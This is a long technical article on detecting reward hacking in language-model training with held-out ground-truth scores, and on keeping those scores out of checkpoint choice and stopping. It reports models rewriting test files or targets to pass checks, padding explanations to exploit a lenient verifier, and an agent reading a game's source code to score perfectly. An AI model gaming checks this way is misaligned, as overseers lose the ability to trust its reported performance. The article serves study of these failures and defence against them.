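# Monitoring reward hacking with held-out ground truth without using it to choose models

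## Reward hacking, the true score, and three ways to use it

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in a way that does not serve the task the score is meant to measure. The best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many such updates, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later pick one to keep.

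The number is usually a proxy score, an imperfect measure of what the developers want. A test suite, for example, checks only some of a program's requirements. A reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) reduces many judgements that depend on context to one value.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this condition rarely holds. If every possible policy (a model's rule for turning situations into actions) counts, including random ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. So a developer cannot expect to find a useful proxy that stays safe under any amount of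 optimisation, and has to check what the optimisation did.

Reward hacking can happen without reinforcement learning, because picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, or rewriting a prompt until its score goes up, also optimizes the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a production system in which one prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

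That precision figure exposed the hack. Researchers call a truer score of this kind the true reward, the gold reward, the ground truth or the oracle. An oracle can be exact, as when a program checks a sum, but often it is just a better judge. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which the paper describes as a stand-in for human judgement and "not a perfect ground truth". Wahi goes further, calling true reward an idealisation in general and concluding that researchers should state what their independent evaluation measures.

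### A coding task with two scores

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task for which both scores are easy to compute. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, an honest answer is 3 × 7 + 5.

The model receives the problem as two files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and `test.py` holds the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it can change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7, or make the checking code return "True" for any answer. The proxy score is 1 whenever `test.py` passes, even if the model has edited it. The oracle checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A hack is an answer with a proxy score of 1 and an oracle score of 0.

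Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the proxy plus a basic reward for correct formatting, and withheld the oracle from training. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions contained hacks, which remained because the filter checked only whether the test passed. After reinforcement learning, one of the fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a hacking rate of 96.3%, which would have looked like mastery of arithmetic to anyone who saw only the proxy score.

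Studies define "hack" differently, and the oracle's labels depend on the definition, so hack rates from different studies may not be comparable. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts any attempted hack whose purpose is shown by the agent's commands, even if the agent later reverted it or a safeguard blocked it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts an answer as a hack only if the model overwrote the test and also failed to write a correct solution. Even with all such answers dropped from training, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

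### The proxy gap

When the two scores share a scale, the simplest summary is the proxy gap, the proxy score minus the oracle score. In Wahi's notation, for a policy $\pi$ with expected proxy score $\hat{J}(\pi)$ and expected true score $J(\pi)$,

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

In the arithmetic task above, where both scores are 0 or 1, the gap is the share of answers that are hacks minus the share that are correct but fail the test. If correct answers almost never fail, the gap is close to the hacking rate.

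In other settings, the gap needs more care because it depends on the scores' units and offset. For example, a reward model that returns the true score plus a constant has a gap equal to that constant, but it ranks every answer correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. Gaps from unrelated benchmarks are therefore not comparable without calibration. Some of the gap may also exist before any optimisation, so Wahi suggests reporting the change from the starting model, $g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$, to distinguish a badly calibrated proxy from one that training has exploited. Wahi also suggests always reporting both scores beside the gap.

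A toy calculation in the same paper shows why. It has five possible outputs, each with a fixed true score, and two faulty proxies. Proxy A overrates outputs that are rare at the start, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The optimiser is a restricted search that stands in for prompt rewriting. The starting proxy scores below are calculated from the distributions Wahi lists.

| | Start: proxy | Start: true | Start: gap | End: proxy | End: true | End: gap |
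|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.300 | 0.309 | −0.008 | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.189 |
| Proxy B | 0.751 | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.870 | 0.042 | 0.828 |

You can't tell from the gap column alone whether the true score rose or fell. Under proxy A, the true score nearly doubles even though the gap grows from zero to 0.19. Under proxy B, the true score collapses, although more than half of the final gap was there before the search began.

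### Observing, selecting, training

Someone who has an oracle can watch it, choose with it, or train on it.

Watching means that the oracle scores the model's outputs and the scores go into a log, but nothing in the run depends on them. The reinforcement-learning runs on the arithmetic task worked this way, as did the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where training used only an imperfect verifier while an exact oracle scored every attempt in parallel. A held-out signal is a measurement that nobody trains on or uses to choose anything. For example, the corrected search for machine-learning pipelines in *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) scores each candidate on validation data, "which drives selection", and on test data, "which drives nothing".

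Choosing with the oracle means using it in the selection rule, the procedure that decides which checkpoint, setting, prompt or method to keep. For example, a researcher trains on the proxy, measures each checkpoint's hacking rate with the oracle, and reports the best one. Although no oracle score affected a parameter update, the reported rate applies only to developers who have an oracle. A team using the same method without one would have kept a different checkpoint. Oracle selection is still legitimate as a way to measure a ceiling. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), which studies vision-language models that pick among several views of an image, includes a selector that uses the correct labels and states that this selector "is not a method". The selector gives the best accuracy that any rule could reach by picking the same number of views from the same candidates. The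 score under study captured 4.5% of the gain available up to that ceiling.

Using the oracle as the reward is only one way to train on it. Khalifa and colleagues compared remedies by how much ground truth each one needs. Rewarding correctness directly requires an exact oracle on every attempt. Penalising hacks during training requires only a detector for edited files, because every hack in their task involves tampering with a file. Cleaning the o4-mini solutions requires the oracle once, before training starts. This worked best: hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement-learning run, and the true score settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition. The result is evidence only for developers who have an oracle to clean the data with.

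Using the oracle to choose among twenty checkpoints passes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of oracle information into the final model, whereas training on the oracle can pass some with every update. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that training against such a detector is doomed but validating with it is a good idea. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a general rule and treats the question as one of what to train on and what to hold out, since what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

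### Routes of leakage

Leakage is any route by which oracle information reaches training, the selection rule or the agent under evaluation. Apart from training data, the usual routes are:

- the choice of checkpoint
- the decision to stop training early
- hyperparameters, meaning the settings that a developer fixes outside the training updates
- the thresholds and settings of detectors
- the choice of which run to publish
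- the agent's own access to the answers or the grader

Early stopping is nearly the same as choosing a checkpoint, because a researcher who ends a run when the oracle score starts to fall has chosen the last checkpoint before the fall. The score can also leak without a written rule or any code, as when someone looks at the oracle curve every morning and adjusts the afternoon's experiments. Wahi lists "repeated analyst decisions" among the routes for leakage, and points out that even aggregate feedback carries information if it keeps influencing selection or stopping.

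Using the true score to tune hyperparameters is easy to overlook because a single number seems harmless. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the true score eventually falls. The paper proposes tuning the sampling setting to the point where the true score peaks, which requires access to a true score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the weights for combining several models on a small calibration sample of gold rewards. Both papers acknowledge that gold rewards are often unavailable. The methods may still be good, but their results assume that calibration data is available.

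Test data can leak into the evaluation of monitors in the same way. A monitor is a classifier, a probe of a model's internal activations, or a language-model judge that scores outputs for signs of reward hacking. Papers often report its quality as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but using the monitor does, and someone has to pick that threshold on labelled data. If the headline accuracy comes from the same data, it is too high. An earlier analysis behind *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on cheap monitors for language models, chose one setting by test accuracy. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the methods' scores by 0 to 1.4 points.

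Choosing which results to publish can leak information from the true score, even when every individual run was clean. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants there in private and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. The votes are a proxy for quality, but the same problem would arise with an oracle, because anyone who sees many scores and publishes one has also used the unpublished scores.

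In the last route, the agent gets at the ground truth itself, without any decision by the researcher. In one run of *Kepler* (2026), a system for playing the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the agent looked around its directory, read all 2,172 lines of a game's source code and scored a perfect 100 without ever having modelled the game. The developers moved the game files out of the workspace, which made accidental discovery less likely, but the files remained readable, so an audit script now flags any recorded access. *RSI-Forge* (2026), a set of research tasks for AI agents, restricts access more tightly. Its evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before the submitted code runs, and the agent gets no held-out scores while it works. These measures don't stop the operator from rerunning the system or selecting by score, which *Kepler* covers in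 a separate policy.

### Twenty identical checkpoints

Suppose a training run produces twenty checkpoints, each of which hacks on exactly 10% of prompts. A researcher draws 100 answers from each, has the oracle label them, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so most measured rates will fall between 4% and 16%.

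The lowest of the twenty will sit well below 10% by luck alone. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tabulate how far the best of several equal candidates leads on average. For twenty candidates with independent normal noise, the lead is 0.418 times the square root of the summed variances. Here the sum is 20 × 3² = 180, its square root is 13.4, and the lead is 5.6 points. The expected lowest rate is therefore about 4.4%. (The normal approximation exaggerates a little. An exact binomial calculation gives about 4.8%.)

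The researcher would report that checkpoint selection had cut hacking by more than half. If the researcher scored the chosen checkpoint again on 100 fresh samples, the measured rate would be about 10%, give or take the same 3 points, because the checkpoint was never better than the others. The apparent improvement comes from selection bias, also known as the winner's curse. These figures are calculated for a hypothetical case.

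| Checkpoints compared | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Expected lowest measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.3% |

Larger samples reduce the bias. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the standard error halves and the expected minimum across twenty checkpoints rises to about 7.2%. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts usually helps too, because an easy batch then improves every checkpoint's score. Zhang and Zhao measured an actual bias about one fifth of what the simple formula predicts.

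Fresh samples remove only the part of the overstatement that comes from noise. If the checkpoints really differ and the best one was chosen with the oracle, a deployment without an oracle could not have made the same choice. The reported rate would then make that deployment look better than it is, even if every measurement were exact.

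## When to stop training: with and without the true score

During training on a proxy, the true score often rises and then falls. A researcher who can measure the true score can keep the checkpoint at the peak, but a developer who can't may train far past it.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They asked how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. The true reward in that setting is human preference, and fitting a curve to it would have taken too many human labels.

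The researchers replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score as they did so. The gold model influenced a run only through the labels used to train the proxy, as human labellers would in practice.

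They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer has become more likely, and it is zero if the model hasn't changed. The curves were simplest as functions of its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives $d \approx 2.4$.

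With the initial model's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Here $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ governs how quickly overoptimisation reverses them. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000.

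Noise in the proxy wouldn't by itself explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, raising the proxy would always raise the true score too, though by less. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers drifting away from those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, a proxy that has learned to favor longer answers might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

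The proxy's curve showed little sign of the peak in the gold score. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the curve, but at large distances it seemed to keep growing roughly in proportion to $d$. A KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It only made the run settle earlier, like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

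The experiment's gold standard was another reward model, which may share the proxies' errors where humans would not. Its language models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and according to the paper, its laws may break down for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also held for methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. That work also used a model, GPT-4, in place of a true gold score.

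### What it is worth to know the peak

On the best-of-n curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true score climbs to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and then falls to 0.9 at $d = 9$, the same as at $d = 1$. A researcher who uses the true score to decide when to stop reports 2.5. A developer who has only the proxy sees it still rising at $d = 5$ and continues, ending with a true score of 0.9 if the computing budget runs out at $d = 9$.

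The reported figure is nearly three times what the developer gets. None of this difference comes from measurement noise, so scoring the $d = 5$ checkpoint again on new prompts would still give 2.5.

The size of the overstatement depends on how far the run overshoots. For the best-of-n curve, with its peak at $d^* = a/2b$,

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{d^*} - 1\right)^2,$$

so an overshoot of 80% leaves 36% of the peak score whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. (The round numbers above are for convenience. Reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.)

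The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak. It peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, which is about 8,100 for the same $a$ and $b$, so coefficients from the two formulas are not comparable. Setting $b$ to 0.383 moves the peak to $d = 5$, where the true score is 1.92. At $d = 9$ the score is 1.42, a loss of 26%, compared with 64% for the other curve.

Four stopping rules cover most of what researchers do. The table applies them to the best-of-n example.

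| Stopping rule | Information it uses | True score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight oracle | The whole oracle curve, after the run has ended | 2.5 |
| Online oracle | Oracle readings so far; ends the run after several declines and keeps the best checkpoint | 2.5 |
| Oracle-free rule | The proxy and anything else a developer would have | 0.9 if it waits for the proxy to stop rising and the run ends at d = 9 |
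| Fixed budget | A distance or number of steps set in advance | 2.1 at d = 3 or d = 7; 0.9 at d = 9 |

The two oracle rules tie here because the curve is smooth and has one peak. Real curves are jagged, so an online rule can stop at a small dip before a higher peak.

### Oracle stopping on recorded training runs

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, measured how much the two oracle rules differ in practice. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive-programming problems, with a reward of 1 whenever a grader accepted the program. In one long run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted programs rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The main experiments chained ten "campaigns" of up to 20 steps, each starting from a checkpoint of the one before.

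Lin then applied both rules to the recorded curves. The online rule ends a campaign after three consecutive declines of more than 2 percentage points from the running peak and takes that peak as its result. The hindsight rule takes the highest value across all steps of all campaigns. The table also covers CARE, a controller that decides after each campaign what to keep and how long to train next.

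| 7-billion-parameter model | Pass rate at the end | Online oracle | Hindsight oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 11.8% | 34.2% | 37.8% |
| Chain with CARE | 13.8% | 35.0% | 47.9% |

Reporting only the hindsight column would make a method that ends at 11.8% look like one that reaches 37.8%. The online column looks fairer, and Lin argues that a deployed system could match it because the rule uses only readings available at the time. Lin also ran a live version, which set each campaign's length to about three steps past the previous campaign's peak and carried the peak checkpoint forward. Its three runs ended at 22.2% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.1% to 28.0%.

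The live runs may have fallen short of 34% for several reasons. The live rule uses the previous campaign's peak to predict the next one, so it differs slightly from the simulated rule. The simulated figure is also a peak reading, which selection bias inflates, while the live figure is a final reading. Finally, a replayed curve can't show what the next campaign would have done from a different starting point, and the starting point can matter a lot. In an earlier experiment with chains of three campaigns, chains that always continued from the best checkpoint ended at 0.4% on Python problems, while plain chains ended at 24.2%.

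In this paper, "oracle" means knowledge of the curve, not a truer score. The pass rate that stops the run is also what training rewards, so a program that fooled the grader would count as a success in every column. The results therefore show the value of good timing but provide little evidence about reward hacking. They do suggest a risk in judging a controller by the score that controls it. After five campaigns, CARE had a higher end-of-campaign pass rate than plain chains, 20.0% to 12.3%. When Lin re-evaluated the final checkpoints on held-out Python problems of matched difficulty, the plain chains did better, 41.5% to 26.8%. With so few runs, chance could account for either order.

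### Stopping on a bound instead of a score

A developer who has no true score can still stop training before that score starts to fall, if they know a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule based on such a limit for small simulated environments, such as grid mazes and random networks of states.

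A policy can be represented by a vector $\eta$ that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of $\eta$, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and the proxy and true reward directions differ by some angle. Training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the boundary of the vectors that policies can produce, it has to turn and follow that boundary. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually it may move against the true reward.

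Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and the policy is currently moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. The true reward can fall only if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. A developer can calculate $\cos\varphi$ without the true reward, because it is the rate at which the proxy is rising, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

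$$\frac{\hat{J}(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat{J}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat{R} \rVert,$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the expected proxy score and $\lVert \hat{R} \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions in which policies can differ. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below half its maximum. If $\theta$ is 10°, training can continue until the gain drops below 17%.

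The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle $\theta$ might start to fall, when most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it where avoiding the fall is essential.

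The weak point is that a developer has to estimate the angle, whereas the researchers could calculate it because they generated both rewards. An estimate that is too small can be as bad as not stopping at all. The researchers suggest, among other options, deriving the angle from expert evaluations of the true reward. This is reasonable, but it uses the oracle again to set one number, and a study that does this should say so.

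It's also unclear how well the rule would work for language models. Estimating $\eta$ takes many sampled runs and gives a noisy answer. In the gold-reward experiments, the proxy kept rising in nearly a straight line against $d$, so the slowdown that triggers the rule might not appear. The two papers measure distance differently, though, so those experiments don't show that the rule would fail.

### Fixed budgets

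A fixed budget removes the need to read the curve, but someone has to choose the budget. In the worked example, a budget that misses the peak by 2 in either direction loses only 0.4 of the 2.5, so even a rough choice is better than continuing to $d = 9$. But if the researcher picks $d = 5$ because an earlier run with the same proxy peaked there, the stopping point still depends on the oracle.

One way to set the KL limit without the gold reward is to base it on the amount of data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) assumes that nobody ever observes the gold reward, and examines how the permitted KL divergence should depend on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, which any developer knows. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data gave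 higher gold scores, which suggests why the number of comparisons should matter.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives a rare direct comparison of how much published results depend on a more generous rule for choosing checkpoints. The paper tests where to branch a model's attempts during reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, so that training can tell good steps from bad. It compares two new methods with two baselines on three models in both subjects, for a total of 24 training runs. The researchers measured accuracy every 20 steps and recomputed the results under three checkpoint rules, because a maximum taken over training is "a known source of optimistic bias".

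| Checkpoint rule | Difference in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single checkpoint by average accuracy (the rule in the main results) | Reference |
| Best checkpoint for each benchmark separately | 0.52 points above the reference |
| Same fixed budget for every run in a comparison | About 1.3 points below the reference |

The last figure is calculated from the paper's reported advantages over the fixed budget, which are 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. As worded, both numbers refer to choosing a checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so one row can combine scores from three different models. The two advantages average 1.85 points, and subtracting 0.52 leaves about 1.3 for the rule in the main results.

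Most of the rankings stay the same when the stopping rule changes. Under every rule, one of the new methods has the best mathematics average on all three models, though it is not always the same one. The scores are less stable. The leading method on OLMo-3-7B drops from 23.3% to 21.2% at the fixed budget, where the other new method scores slightly higher. On code with Qwen3-4B, a baseline moves into first place. The baselines gain slightly more from choosing the peak, perhaps partly because some of them ran longer. On OLMo-3-7B mathematics, one baseline ran for 460 steps, which gave it 23 chances at a high reading, while the leading new method ran for 340 steps and had 17.

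Even this fixed budget depended partly on the evaluation scores, because the researchers trained each group of runs until accuracy stopped improving appreciably. The comparison used exact answer checking and showed no sign of hacking, so it is a useful baseline for the effect of ordinary checkpoint selection, which can add more than a point by itself.

### Stopping on a downstream score by design

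Some developers do have a truer score during training, and it would be wasteful not to act on it. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such a score to stop jobs on cloud platforms where many customers fine-tune models on shared processors. Its scheduler periodically evaluates each job on downstream benchmarks. After two consecutive declines, it ends the job, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

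The researchers tested the rule in a simulator. Most of the simulated jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 60% of those showed a reward-hacking pattern in which the downstream score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through the job and then fell. The other 40% kept improving. The scheduler could not see the labels saying which jobs were hacking. The researchers held out those labels and used them only to grade its decisions, but they did not hold out the downstream score.

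| Stopping rule | Precision (stopped jobs that were hacking) | Recall (hacking jobs stopped) | False-positive rate (healthy jobs stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in the downstream score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed stop saved the most computing time of the three, but it did so by cutting off most of the healthy jobs. EvalStop's advantage shrinks as the evaluations get noisier. When the noise standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.12, its precision fell from 91.3% to 81.1% and its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 14.0%. EvalStop also saved less than 1% of the planned computation when evaluations came only every 30% of training.

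These figures come only from simulated curves, and Zhang and colleagues name replaying the rule on real training records as the main missing test. The simulation also makes the task easier than it might be in practice, because the downstream score falls in every hacking job and the rule detects that fall. If a model also learned to exploit the downstream benchmark, its score would not fall, and the rule would let the job run to the end.

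The rule can also stop healthy jobs that have levelled off. If the true score is flat and the noise in each reading is independent, any three readings in a row have a one-in-six chance of descending, which triggers the rule. Over six readings, about the number each simulated job received, the rule would stop just over half of such jobs. Stopping a flat job does little harm to the model, but counting it as a detected hack would be wrong.

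If the downstream score decides when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep, it is no longer independent evidence about that checkpoint. Selection bias inflates the score at the chosen point. The curve up to that point will also look healthy in every job, because the rule discards whatever came after. And the result doesn't show how the same training would turn out on a platform without the benchmark.

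That last objection doesn't apply to a customer whose platform always runs the benchmark, since the stopping rule is part of the product. To find out how good the model is, the customer still needs an evaluation that isn't used to stop the job. New questions from the same benchmark would correct for a score that was high by luck when training stopped, but detecting a model that has learned to exploit the benchmark takes a different kind of test.

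## Logging an exact or stronger judge beside the training reward

A stopping rule based only on the training reward can't detect a hack that earns high reward. Researchers can catch the hack by logging a more accurate score beside the reward and plotting both against training steps.

Reward hacking is hard to detect without the second score. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. They compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training produces the same answers, rewards and updates with the same probabilities. Any alarm computed from that record alone must therefore go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that the alarm has no other information about correctness, so someone who knows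 what a typical hack looks like may do better.

In their language-model experiment, the model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. The model had seen some hacks in an initial round of fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its test answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

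### A task with an exact oracle

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* logs both scores on a task where the oracle is exact. In this task, a model explains the decisions of gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each case combines ten features of an action, including the tool, the target domain, the user's role and any prior violations, and there are 124,416 possible cases. The model receives a case, the rules and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites exactly the features that determined the decision.

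Because the gate is a program, the oracle can run it on all 124,416 cases and store the results. To test a set of features, the oracle holds them fixed and looks up every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so the oracle can test them all and find every minimal sufficient reason.

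The true score combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, $R$, is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose a gate blocked a request because the user was unauthenticated and the target was a public website. An explanation that cites those two features scores 1. If it also cites the user's role, precision drops to 2/3 and the score to 0.8.

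### Fifteen runs with two curves each

The researchers started every run from the same fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 on gates kept out of training. At each of 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one case, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If all eight scored the same, the step did not change the model.

Two control runs used the oracle as the reward, and the other thirteen runs used a flawed verifier. The table gives the true score at step 150, with two values where the researchers ran two random seeds.

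| Training reward | How it differs from the oracle | Final true score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | No difference | 0.838, 0.905 | Control |
| Sufficiency | Gives full marks to any sufficient set, however padded | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the text states the right decision | 0.714 | Starved |
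| 5% noise | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 5% of the time | 0.821 | Diluted |
| 15% noise | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
| 30% noise | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Stale policy | Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | Harmless |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | Harmless |

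In the hacked runs, the proxy score rose and the true score fell further behind it from the first steps. One sufficiency run ended with a proxy score of 0.940 and a true score of 0.667 on the held-out gates. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, so its precision was 0.375, its recall 1 and its true score 0.55, but its proxy score was 1.00. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got shorter over the same period, so a check on length would have missed the hack.

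In the starved run, the proxy is at its ceiling almost from the start because every explanation states the right decision. All eight explanations therefore tie, and 137 of the 150 steps change nothing. The gap is large, but the model hasn't learned to exploit anything. The model can still drift. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a second implementation, one starved run lost as much true score as the sufficiency run with the same seed, while its proxy stayed at the ceiling throughout.

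In the diluted runs, the proxy stays below the true score, and the gap grows with the noise. The true score levels off early. In the harmless runs, the proxy can be far too low (stale policy) or a little too high (the language-model judge), but the true score stays close to that of the controls. Training compares explanations within a group, so an error that shifts all eight scores equally cancels out, and the verifier only has to rank the explanations correctly.

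### Why optimism gets exploited

Before training, the researchers tested each verifier on prepared texts whose cited features they knew. They measured its selection error (how often it ranks the worse of two texts higher) and its signed gap (the average of its score minus the true score). A positive gap means the verifier is optimistic, and a negative gap means it is pessimistic.

The sufficiency verifier's mistakes all favour citing every feature. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so citing everything always earns full marks, and the model can get there one feature at a time. Random noise offers no such path because the model can't predict which features the verifier will misread. At 15% noise, the verifier misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations, which lowers scores on average and blurs the difference between good and bad explanations.

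A pessimistic verifier can still do a lot of damage. The sufficiency and 15% noise verifiers had similar selection errors, 0.209 and 0.192. Compared with the control average of 0.871, the sufficiency runs lost 0.204 and 0.232 of true score, and the noise runs lost 0.193 and 0.223. The paper's claim that optimism does more harm rests on a fitted formula,

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that changed the model. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the sufficiency runs, between a third and a half of the steps changed nothing, whereas every step counted in the noise runs. Optimism therefore did more harm per effective step, but the final models were about equally bad.

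The second implementation gives clearer evidence. With the same base model and a matching setup, the sufficiency reward lowered the true score by 0.083 and 0.093 in two seeds, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012, which is within the margin of error. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, but the size of the loss did not replicate. The formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for one of these runs, but the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers could not explain why the losses in their original runs were so much larger.

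A developer who saw only the proxy would have seen near-perfect scores from the sufficiency verifier, even though the model had become worse. The noisy verifiers gave scores below the true performance, so the developer would at least have had a reason to investigate.

The oracle affected these runs indirectly, through the choice of training recipe. Under an earlier recipe, a control run collapsed to a true score of 0.401, and a run with 15% noise fell to 0.083. The researchers then halved the learning rate, doubled the group size and capped the size of each update, and they used the new recipe for all fifteen runs. A developer with only a noisy verifier would have had to find stable settings without these true scores.

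### Eight episodes or ninety-six

During training, the researchers checked the model every 25 steps on eight held-out episodes, each one case from one gate. After training, they rescored the final models on all 96. The standard error is about 0.02 on 96 episodes, so it should be about 0.07 on eight, which is as large as many of the differences between verifiers.

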